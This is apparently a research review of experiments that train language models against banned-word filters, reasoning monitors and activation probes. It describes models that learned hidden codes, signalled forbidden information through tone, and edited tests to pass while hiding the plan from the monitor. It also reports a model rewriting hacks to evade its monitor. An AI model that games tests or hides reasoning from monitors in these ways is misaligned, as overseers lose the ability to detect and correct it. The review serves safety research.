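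Among 7,200 texts, Tailor and colleagues found 706 whose messages they could reconstruct from patterns that the instructions hadn't specified, and Gemini wrote 675 of them. This shows that the models had some ability to invent the form of a code, though the instructions had already told them to hide a message and given them a rule for converting it. Tailor and colleagues identified some of the patterns only after looking at the texts, so they treat this result as exploratory.

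Reading hidden messages was often harder than writing them. From the same 158 texts containing one of these patterns, Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT 19 and Claude 1. But Gemini often seems to have filled in a plausible word instead of reading what was there. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini gave the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in 4.

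In a separate set of 72 texts by Gemini, Claude recovered 5 messages under the original instructions and 57 after Tailor and colleagues explained how to extract the hidden symbols. GPT improved from 16 to 30. Claude could do most of the decoding once it knew the extraction method, so it had mainly lacked a convention shared with Gemini. In RL nobody supplies that convention, and the model has to find it through the reward.

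## Training against a list of banned words

Skaf and colleagues showed that RL can find such a convention when the code is simple enough. They rewarded small models for correct answers and penalized them for using words from a banned list in their written reasoning. The models normally needed these words to solve the task. In some runs, they learned to write substitutes without being prompted to, and otherwise reasoned much as before. This is the closest published demonstration that a penalty on text can teach a model to encode content, but the monitor was only a pattern matcher.

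### A reward that favours substitutes

*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an account of two of these experiments, explains how the training worked. The model was Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. In one task it had to keep track of a coin through a series of flips. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0. A simple program counted the banned strings in the reasoning, and if it found n of them, the model received

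reward = task reward − (1 − e^(−0.075n))

The penalty never reaches 1, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. The model also gains most from removing the last few banned strings. Going from 20 strings to 19 adds about 0.017 points, while going from one to none adds 0.072.

At first, however, this reward can also favour guessing without reasoning. The coin task has only two possible answers, so a guess earns 0.5 points on average, while a correct solution with ten banned strings earns 0.47. The untrained model wrote long solutions full of such strings, so if the penalty began too early, the model could cut nearly all its reasoning and lose its accuracy. The experimenters therefore applied no penalty for the first 10 training steps, then banned "Heads" and "Tails", and after step 20 also banned the letters "H" and "T". They also strengthened a training term that keeps the model's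 output varied, because in earlier runs the model had stopped trying different ways of writing.

### Substitutes in arithmetic, coins and stories

In the arithmetic task, the model had to break a multiplication into smaller steps. The experimenters extended the banned list twice, and each time the model wrote something else instead.

| Banned strings | What the model wrote instead |
|---|---|
| the asterisk | "times" |
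| seven strings, including "times" and "by" | a typesetting command for a multiplication dot |
| about 70 words and symbols suggested by ChatGPT | another character that looks like an asterisk |

All three substitutes kept their ordinary meaning, so a person would have understood them at once. Similarly, in a quick test with logic puzzles about imaginary creatures, the model misspelled the made-up word "tumpus" when the experimenters banned it.

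The coin task offered fewer ready-made synonyms, and the model adopted new labels. Several runs used S for heads and D for tails, one used P and D, and one used R and L. Another replaced the letters H and T with lookalike characters. The labels may not have been completely arbitrary. A reader of the account suggested that S and D stood for "same" and "different", and in the run the experimenters analysed most closely, S seemed to mean that the coin had landed on the same side as before. A language model acting as monitor might have worked out what the labels meant.

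Skaf and colleagues penalised a model for using certain names in a task built around stories. The model learned to replace those names and also others that they had never penalised, so it had learned something more general than a list of swaps. A developer might keep a second banned list out of training as an independent check. If both lists contain the same kind of word, training against the first may also teach the model to avoid the words on the second.

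### Whether the new labels did any work

Text in a model's reasoning is load-bearing if the model relies on it to reach the right answer. A model that stops writing "Heads" may have encoded its reasoning in new labels, which are then load-bearing. Or it may have internalised the reasoning, so that the calculation happens in the network's activations and the model doesn't rely on the labels it writes. The difference matters for oversight because a monitor can in principle decode load-bearing labels, but it can't recover internalised reasoning from the text.

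Skaf and colleagues tested this by writing the beginning of the solution and letting the trained model finish it. The version of the test in *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* used 320 samples and one more label.

| Text supplied to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" with no label | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" and the label for heads | 56% |
| "Flip 1:" and the label for tails | 55% |
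| "Flip 1:" and the label for "same as before" | 50% |

The task gives each flip relative to the previous one, so an error in the first label reverses every label after it. A fixed first label is right about half the time. If the model relied on it completely, accuracy should fall to about 50%, and if the model ignored it, accuracy should stay at 98%. The results are close to 50%. Supplying "Flip 1:" alone didn't lower accuracy, so the interruption itself wasn't the cause.

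A forced error in this test shows which source the model follows when the text and its internal calculation disagree, but not whether the model needed the text. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) point out this limit for similar tests of their own in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. Large current models can track a coin almost perfectly without writing anything down, though small models do seem to need the text. Anwar and colleagues measured the gain of 52 percentage points with substitute words on this same coin task.

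### Why many runs failed

Encoding was difficult to produce in the coin task, even with a reward schedule designed to encourage it. With the final settings, only one of three runs learned both to solve the task and to avoid the penalty. A quick trial with a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

The hard part for the model was discovering a code that worked. When the prompt suggested a pair of codewords, the model learned to use them quickly and every time. Training also went faster the more ready-made encoded solutions the experimenters mixed into the replies the model learned from. Successful runs often made no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly, which is what we would expect if the model learned quickly once it found a working label.

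The experimenters were surprised at how long the model could stay stuck. Its reasoning had sometimes shrunk to a list of H's and T's, and changing a single H to almost any other letter would have raised the reward. By the formula above, the gain with six flips would have been about 0.05 points. But a model that is nearly certain to write H or T at that position almost never samples anything else. In the arithmetic task, by contrast, "times" was already a normal way to write a multiplication, so the model could easily find it by sampling.

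### What a segment filter would have seen

The monitor in these experiments read the complete reasoning but only counted short strings. A segment filter with the same list would have found nearly all the same strings, missing only those split by a segment boundary, so the result applies quite directly to segment filters that match word patterns. If developers train a model against such a filter while the content still earns reward, the model may learn to use words that aren't on the list. Carrying information between segments, as Frost's filter does, wouldn't prevent this, because no segment would contain any part of a listed word.

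The experiments are much weaker evidence about spreading. Each replaced word earns its own small gain in reward, whereas spreading would require coordinated changes. Spreading also would have earned nothing here, because the monitor counted a banned string wherever it appeared. Since the models had no reason to try it, their failure to do so is little evidence about whether they could. The misspelled "tumpus" is the closest example because it breaks up a listed pattern, but only within a single word.

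In the coin task the model read its own labels, so any private code would work. A chatbot's reply has to make sense to a user or a grader, so training a chatbot against a banned list would more plausibly produce readable substitutes, like those in the arithmetic task, than private labels. Readable substitutes are easier for the model to find, but a monitor that understands language is also more likely to recognise them.

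Finally, the banned content was harmless. Safety training does not discourage a model from naming the side of a coin, but a model asked for weapons instructions will often refuse, and refusing also avoids the penalty.

### Hidden signals that nobody requested

Before Skaf and colleagues, *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) reported that models trained against an overseer had begun to pass concealed information to one another without being told how. Later papers treat this as the first sign that such signalling can emerge from optimisation alone. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) notes that the experiment involved several agents and an unusual mixture of RL and supervised training, so it may not represent ordinary RL.

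Their own paper, from Google DeepMind, found a similar effect in a more standard setup. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten text. A second copy of Gemini Flash, which did not change during training, read the rewritten text and penalised any direct or indirect mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

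With ordinary RL, the model's decisions became more accurate than the finances alone would allow, and the average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model conveyed nationality through the tone of its text. For the same income and expenses, it presented a Welsh applicant's finances as reassuring and an English applicant's as a cause for concern. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the decisions changed too.

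This is closer to spreading than anything in the banned-word experiments. The bias appeared in several remarks about income, expenses and the size of the loan, each of which could pass for ordinary caution or optimism. But the whole text conveyed only about one bit, and Anwar and colleagues later showed on this task that an untrained model can read such a tone.

The monitor may not have caused the signalling either. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it tried. The reward for accurate decisions was enough to make the model signal nationality through tone.

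Their remedy, also called MONA, trains the model to rewrite the application using only the score for the rewritten text, so a later correct decision no longer reinforces a slanted summary. Models trained this way reached about the best accuracy possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect their decisions. The method can't help when the forbidden content is rewarded within a single step, as it would be if a grader scored one complete chatbot reply.

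### Learned monitors

A list of banned words misses synonyms, so the natural extension is to train against a monitor that can recognise them. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, published in October 2025, describes an attempt to do this on mathematics problems. The model earned reward for correct answers and for reasoning that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, didn't recognise as mathematics or normal English. The prompt allowed the reasoning to be strange.

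Against the first version of the monitor, the model wrote a long passage of nonsense, which lowered the monitor's rating of the whole text, and then solved the problem in plain language. The trick no longer worked against a stronger version that had to find the lines that looked most like mathematics and rate only those. Against this version, the model never found a code that helped it solve problems, even after about 4,000 steps and a billion tokens. The difference between the two monitors' results is a reason for a service to judge the most suspicious part of a reply separately, as well as the whole. The failure to find a code is weaker evidence, because the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the experimenter tried few training settings.

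*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports a test of the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that Skaf and colleagues used for coins and arithmetic. The model had to solve simple equations, and it earned extra reward if a monitor, a language model that read its reasoning, predicted that the answer would be wrong. It learned to leave out steps. The monitor then rejected almost all of its reasoning, but accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60% because the model couldn't always do the missing steps internally. A 7-billion-parameter model deceived the monitor almost completely without the same loss of accuracy.

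These models had mostly internalised their reasoning instead of encoding it. To discourage this, the researchers added a reward for reasoning that made the model's own answer more predictable. In one of five runs with the smaller model, they also told the monitor to expect missing steps. That run produced reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow, but the model could no longer solve the equations. In three other runs, the model partly succeeded at both tasks, sometimes by writing errors into its reasoning and then ignoring them. In the remaining run, the model stopped trying to mislead the monitor and explained its steps in full.

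Schulz and colleagues helped explain these mixed results by separating abilities that the earlier experiments had combined. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model, with GPT-5-mini as a monitor that rated how suspicious each visible answer looked. The prompt explained the code, so the experiment tested whether the model could learn to use a code, not whether it would invent one.

| What the model had to do | Result of RL |
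|---|---|
| Calculate in an obvious code, with no attempt to look normal | nearly perfect almost at once |
| Hide given numbers in an ordinary-looking answer | nearly perfect within about 100 steps |
| Calculate step by step in a code hidden in an ordinary-looking answer | 69% of values correct after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50% |

The coin labels belong in the first row. Anyone reading them could tell something was odd, even without knowing what they meant. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the combined task is so much harder because the model has to read its last hidden value, update it, hide the result and continue the ordinary text while producing a single token.

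They regard this as good news for monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it is less reassuring about replies. A chatbot that spread forbidden content across segments would often be passing on something it already knew. That is more like hiding numbers it was given, which the model learned easily, than like doing a hidden calculation.

Hidden calculation also became easy when the visible task left many choices open. In one such task, the model tried different ways of packing items into a limited space and could choose which combinations to try first. The 35-billion-parameter model learned to calculate through these choices within about 20 steps when each correctly hidden value earned reward. When only the final answer earned reward, it failed, but a 397-billion-parameter model succeeded by step 30. Schulz and colleagues warn that AI agents make many similarly free choices in their work,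 such as what to name variables in a program.

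## Training against a monitor that reads the model's reasoning

Swapping a few words is rarely enough to evade a monitor that can recognise synonyms and paraphrases. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that when OpenAI made such a monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model continued to cheat on programming tasks but stopped writing that it was going to.

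### How much the reasoning gave away

The work began while OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model, which writes a chain of thought before it acts. For each task, the model had to change a codebase so that a set of automatic tests passed. It found two hacks that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them.

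The monitor was GPT-4o, which was much weaker at programming than the model it monitored, and it had simple instructions to look for hacking. One version read the model's reasoning, actions and final output, while the other read only the actions and output. Baker and colleagues compared both with a text search that could detect the two hacks in hindsight.

| | Monitor with the reasoning | Monitor without it |
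|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 93% | 40% |
| Skipped tests caught | 97% | 80% |
| Both hacks together | 95% | 60% |
| Share of flags that were one of these hacks | 77% | 81% |

The last row understates the accuracy of both monitors, because they were meant to flag any misbehaviour and some of their other flags were probably correct. The monitor that read the reasoning flagged the skipped tests before the human team noticed them. It also caught rarer hacks that worked only on particular tasks, such as opening leftover files that contained the reference solution.

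Baker and colleagues explain why the reasoning was so revealing. A model chooses each token based on the text so far, so writing that it will skip the tests makes it more likely to skip them. RL then reinforces whatever reasoning led to a reward. Because the model first learned from human writing, the most useful reasoning is likely to be in ordinary language. The stated plan's effect on later actions also gave some hope that penalising the plan would reduce the hacking itself.

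### Adding the verdict to the reward

To test this, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on the same kind of task. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed all the tests as the model had left them but failed at least one of the original tests. This definition missed other forms of cheating, such as writing the expected answers directly into the code. The GPT-4o monitor in this experiment read only the reasoning.

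When the reward did not include the monitor, the model cheated more and more as training went on. By the halfway point, the unchanged monitor caught almost every case because the model was writing out its plans more openly.

In a second run, an attempt earned a reward only if the tests passed and the monitor didn't flag the reasoning. This model wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first one. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical case, the model wrote about which files to inspect and what to double-check, then edited a test so that it would always pass. A developer who relied only on the monitor's flags would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

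The model improved early in training and began concealing its cheating later, so a developer could in principle stop in between and keep the better model. Baker and colleagues could see the change because they had an independent way to measure cheating, which developers lack for most real tasks.

### Why omission paid better than honesty

Under this reward, a hack with a stated plan earned nothing if the monitor caught it, while a hack with no stated plan earned the full reward. An honest attempt earned the reward only if the solution worked.

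The table shows a simplified version of this training with invented numbers. At the start, 60% of attempts are open hacks, 2% are hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention, and 38% are honest. The monitor catches every open hack, and 30% of the honest attempts succeed. After each round, training discards the attempts that got no reward, and the next round has the same mix as those that remain.

| Round | Open hacks | Unmentioned hacks | Honest attempts |
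|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| 2 | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| 3 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 4 | 0% | 66% | 34% |

Hacking first falls from 62% of attempts to 15%, then rises to 66%, and after the first round the monitor finds nothing. Hacks that the model's reasoning doesn't mention spread because they always earn the reward, while honest attempts usually fail. This advantage would shrink if the model became better at the tasks, and disappear if every honest attempt succeeded. Real training is also more gradual, but the example shows how a monitor can reduce hacking early in training and miss most of it later.

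The model could also learn omission easily. Editing a test takes little planning, so the model could leave the plan out of its reasoning without doing the task any worse. Unlike spreading or encoding, omission doesn't require a reader to recover anything, because the reward came directly from the tests on the edited code. Baker and colleagues note that hacks this simple escaped detection only because the monitor didn't read the model's actions.

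The researchers also tested the monitor as a filter on the models' solutions. A model produced up to 32 solutions to each task, and the system accepted the first one the monitor didn't flag. Midway through training, the model trained without the monitor often failed to produce an acceptable solution because its reasoning kept revealing its hacks. The model trained against the monitor could always produce one, but from about a quarter of the way into training, its accepted solutions were increasingly hacks. The rate for the other model stayed low. The monitor therefore gave better protection when it hadn't been used in training, although it left some tasks without an answer.

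### Whether omission carries over to new tasks

A developer might hope that a model that has learned to hide one kind of cheating would stay open about others. In 2026, experimenters tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information. The prompt told the models to ignore the leak, but the reward favoured answers that used it. There were four kinds of task:

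- general-knowledge questions with leaked scores from a grader, which pointed to a wrong answer
- factual questions on which the user had already stated a belief
- choices between pieces of code, where a faulty one passed the leaked tests
- decisions in which the immoral option benefited the user

The experimenters trained the models on three of these, mixed with ordinary questions, and tested them on the fourth. They also used a set of medical questions in which the user held a false and dangerous belief. During training, a language model penalised any admission of using the leak. In some runs it judged the reasoning, and in others only the summary written for the user.

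When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models used the leak at close to the maximum rate on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. On unseen tasks, they still chose the rewarded kind of answer, and detection stayed near zero. These are the clearest results from four runs, so they show that this can happen, but not that it usually does. The effect was less consistent when the experimenters removed the formatting that had marked the leak during training. The larger model then concealed its use of the leak on only two of the four unseen tasks.

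A penalty on the summary alone had a similar effect. On one medical question, the model wrote as if it were unsure about basic first aid for burns, then agreed with the user, who favoured essential oils. Nobody had penalised its reasoning or trained it on medical questions.

This matters for segment filters because they usually judge the visible reply. If developers put a filter's verdict in the reward, they may also make the model's reasoning less informative. That would weaken a second monitor that reads the reasoning, even if they had kept that monitor out of training. The experiments used small models and artificial questions that the models could answer without written reasoning, so they don't show how often this happens in commercial training.

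### When the model needs its reasoning

It is much harder for a model to leave out reasoning steps that it needs for the task. Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to justify itself to a reasoning monitor, but gained nothing from extra reasoning when RL also targeted an output monitor. However, these experiments used several orders of magnitude less compute than production training.

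Better instructions for the monitor can also help. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, the 7-billion-parameter model that had deceived its monitor almost completely stopped trying to once the researchers told the monitor to watch for missing steps in the model's reasoning.

In early 2026, models also had little control over their reasoning when asked to change it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lowercase. Frontier models' compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised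 compliance only slightly.

This test is weak evidence of what a model could learn from thousands of scored attempts, because following an instruction is different from learning through reward. In the same study, RL on mathematics reduced one small model's control of its reasoning by more than a factor of ten. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase this control. It also found that base models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

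The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

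These results weaken a reassuring point that Baker and colleagues suggested about the 2025 experiment, that complex hacks might be much harder to carry out without explicit reasoning. As models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down, they can leave the plan out of their written reasoning on harder tasks without losing reward.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no verdict to evade. It improved monitorability in all three deliberately degraded models they tested, one of which had been trained against a monitor.

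### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if this makes the model less capable or more expensive. They call this drawback a monitorability tax. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) also asked frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. By 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to keep the model's reasoning from affecting its reward, and both found that they had sometimes failed.

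In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score replies according to learned preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same problem.

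Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The model probably wasn't relying on a hidden code in the exact wording of its reasoning, because its performance on mathematics problems didn't suffer when Anthropic replaced that reasoning with a paraphrase.

A paraphrase test can't detect omissions, though, because it can only reword what the model wrote. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may leave out important information, but argues that the written reasoning then can't help the model think about that information, which limits how sophisticated any concealed planning can be. This argument is reassuring about complicated schemes, but a hack as simple as editing a test wouldn't require much planning.

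*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises how the error happened and counts it as at least the second independent incident. An earlier error had exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

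Redwood estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the larger error and that a couple of person-weeks would have produced a fairly reliable check. It suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of the examples contain reasoning, the chance that all 100 look clean is about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have about a 99% chance of missing an error that affects 0.01% of examples. For rarer errors, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in many examples and checks whether the reward changes.

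Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood doubts that the accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's. He thinks Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and replies, so ordinary training on replies also shapes the reasoning. That would be the same carry-over that appeared in the Qwen experiments after a penalty on summaries.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

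Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect training on reasoning, applied it to earlier training runs and found that some graders had seen recent models' reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

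OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects, mainly because access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' rewards, and the models' scores on a monitorability test stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the monitorability score.

The company also deliberately applied pressure to reasoning in several experiments, for example by favouring reasoning that sounded more confident. The amounts of RL it tried weren't enough to change the properties it measured. All but one of the experiments applied this pressure to more samples than the accidents had affected for any released model.

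Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It was still concerned about rare statements that an average score wouldn't reflect. Suppose a model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader sees, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. The penalty would apply to 15 of every million training attempts. With enough training, the model might still learn to leave such statements out, while its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed this kind of evidence.

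Training data can also pass on the effects of earlier pressure. Redwood points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model might inherit unrevealing reasoning even if nobody penalises its own. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* provides some support for this. On most of its tasks, models learned to hide their reasoning in ordinary-looking text only when they were trained to imitate worked examples, and RL and examples in the prompt weren't enough.

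### From reasoning monitors to segment filters

Models trained against a monitor that understood language first learned to omit or justify what the monitor would flag, rather than hide it in a code. Hidden codes were rare and appeared mostly where experimenters had explained a code or added further incentives. A model trained against a segment filter that understands language would probably also learn simpler strategies first, though they would take a different form.

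In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the monitor penalised a written plan but didn't read the code that contained the cheating. A segment filter usually checks the forbidden content itself, so a model that leaves the content out has complied. The closest equivalent to leaving out the plan would be to put the content somewhere the filter doesn't look, such as a file or a message to another program. If the grader still rewards the content there, this is easier to learn than spreading it over several segments. A developer who trains against a segment filter should therefore compare what the grader can read with what the filter can read.

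Justification might work less well against a segment filter than against a guard that reads the whole reply. A reassuring explanation in the first paragraph can influence how a whole-reply guard classifies the fifth. A segment filter checks the fifth paragraph without access to the first, so the model would have to include a justification in each suspicious segment.

Spreading resembles omission because each segment leaves out something the filter needs to recognise the content. But spreading also requires the missing part to appear in another segment and the grader to reward the combination. The model in Baker and colleagues' experiment faced neither requirement, which is one reason to expect spreading to take longer to learn.

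Repeated feedback could still make an unusual solution easier to find. Anthropic tested this by asking Mythos Preview to rewrite examples of reward hacking so that its training monitor would be less likely to flag them. After a single rewrite, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still flagged every kind of hack often enough for Anthropic to treat it as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic doesn't train against this monitor, so it considers the second test unrealistically severe. A developer who rewards a model for passing a segment filter would give it less informative feedback, but over many more attempts.

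## Training against a detector that reads internal activations

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model against a probe that reads its activations can produce an honest model or one that cheats undetected. The outcome depends largely on the weights of the probe's penalty and the KL penalty. Developers might hope that such training won't teach the model to hide anything, because a model that leaves a plan out of its written reasoning still has to compute what it will do, and a probe can read the activations involved.

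### A probe in the reward

Researchers build a probe for deception by recording a model's activations on honest and deceptive replies, then fitting a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier learns which activation patterns tend to accompany deception in those examples, so it may do worse on a kind of deception that the examples didn't include.

Earlier studies of training against probes had directly rewarded models for harmful output. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted cheating to arise from an ordinary task, so they built a coding environment in which a model can pass the tests by hard-coding the expected answers. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) adapts this environment and describes how it works. Each problem has one visible test, which determines the reward, and a few hidden tests, which only measure whether the solution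 is genuine. Suppose the task is to square a number and the visible test checks that 3 gives 9. A program that always returns 9 earns the reward but fails the hidden tests.

When Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B without a monitor, 126 of 128 final solutions passed the visible test and failed a hidden one. Their version of the environment subtracts a small amount from the reward for longer code, which slightly favours a one-line cheat. Wong and colleagues caution that such incentives may affect how well results carry over to other settings, and left these incentives out of their own environment.

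During training, the probe's score serves as the monitor penalty in the reward, with weight λ, and the usual KL penalty applies.

### Four possible outcomes

The model may remain honest, or it may cheat openly because the penalty is too small to matter. *The Obfuscation Atlas* adds two ways to cheat undetected, which it calls obfuscated policy and obfuscated activations. To tell these two apart, one can run the finished text through the original model and apply the probe there, as the last column of the table shows.

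| Outcome | What the model writes | Probe score in the trained model | Probe score in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | a general solution | low | low |
| Openly deceptive | a hard-coded answer | high | high |
| Obfuscated policy | a hard-coded answer, typically with a justification | low | low |
| Obfuscated activations | a hard-coded answer | low | high |

Both models read the same text, so any difference between their scores must come from changed activations. This difference is called representation drift.

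An honest model and one with an obfuscated policy both get low scores in both columns, so only a separate check of behaviour, such as the hidden tests, can distinguish them. A low score can also mean that the probe isn't working. Zhou and Tao's probe passed its test before training, but during training they read it at a different token, where its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. In all three runs, at least 95% of the final solutions were hacks.

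### Why the penalty acts on the text

In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, activations drifted during RL with or without a penalty, and the penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. They also argue mathematically that policy-gradient methods, the family of RL algorithms commonly used for language models, should behave this way. The general reasoning starts from the average reward that training tries to increase:

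J = Σ π(y) × [R(y) − λ × s(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes reply y, R(y) is the task reward and s(y) is the probe's score. The model's weights determine π(y) and also affect s(y), because the same text can produce different activations under different weights.

A small change in the weights can therefore raise J in two ways. It can make well-rewarded replies more likely, or it can lower the probe's score for replies the model already writes. The full gradient, which gives the direction in which J rises fastest, has a term for each:

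∇J = E[(R(y) − λ × s(y)) × ∇ log π(y)] − λ × E[∇s(y)]

where E is an average over replies sampled from the model. The term with ∇ log π(y) changes the text, and the term with ∇s(y) changes the activations behind a given text.

An ordinary policy-gradient method calculates only the text term. Once the probe has scored a reply, the method treats the reward as a plain number, like a grade from a person, and doesn't calculate how different activations would have changed it.

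The clearest example is a weight that affects the activations the probe reads but not the next token. Changing this weight could lower the penalty without changing the text. But ∇ log π(y) is zero with respect to this weight, so the policy-gradient update doesn't change it, however large λ is. If the developers also calculated the gradient through the probe, the activation term would change the weight in the direction that lowers the probe's score.

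In a real model, most weights affect both the text and the activations, so any update that makes some replies more likely also changes the activations as a side effect. Other studies of RL have found such changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked internal features over 13 checkpoints and found a gradual shift, concentrated in about ten features and strongest in the later layers.

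Drift can make an old probe unreliable even if the activations still contain the information. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), RL rotated the direction that best separated reasoning from factual recall, but a newly fitted probe could still distinguish them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes a similar result from *The Obfuscation Atlas*. When probes were refitted on the trained model, the one for the coding task still separated hacked from honest code, but those for deception in general did much worse.

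A segment filter doesn't have this problem, because it reads only text and has its own rules or weights. But for the same reason, a penalty from a segment filter can act only through the text, and the penalty could reinforce spreading forbidden content across segments, among other changes.

### A disagreement about drift

Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty could teach a model to shift its activations. In their runs with a probe penalty, the model first settled on hacks that the probe had misjudged from the start. Its activations shifted only after hacking had become common. By the end, the probe scored them 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the original model's activations on the same text.

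Two other results suggest that the penalty contributed to this shift. Drift was somewhat greater when the penalty made up more of the reward, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.24). Drift also did not appear when the experimenters discarded flagged replies instead of penalising them. If drift were purely a side effect of RL, it shouldn't have depended on how they used the probe.

Wong and colleagues describe their finding as contrary to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, but they don't reconcile the two in their main discussion. The penalty may be selecting among texts whose activations have already drifted in different directions. Suppose the probe originally scores two wordings of the same hack at 0.8, and ordinary training happens to move one to 0.6 and the other to 1.0, so the average drift is zero. With a penalty, the lower-scoring wording earns more reward. If it grows to 90% of the hacks,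 the average drift becomes −0.16, even though no update targeted the activations behind either wording.

This explanation would leave the mathematical argument intact, but either way a developer's probe becomes less reliable as training continues. This can happen even when the probe succeeds in stopping the hack. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment, and it suppressed hacking well. They found no drift when they repeated those three runs with the same random seeds, but the average drift was −0.32 in seven runs with new seeds.

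One response is to keep refitting the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this by calculating gradients through the probe, so training could change the activations directly. Against a fixed probe, the models soon removed the signal but still complied with harmful requests. Updating the probe after every training step substantially reduced harmful compliance. In a separate experiment on honesty, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe.

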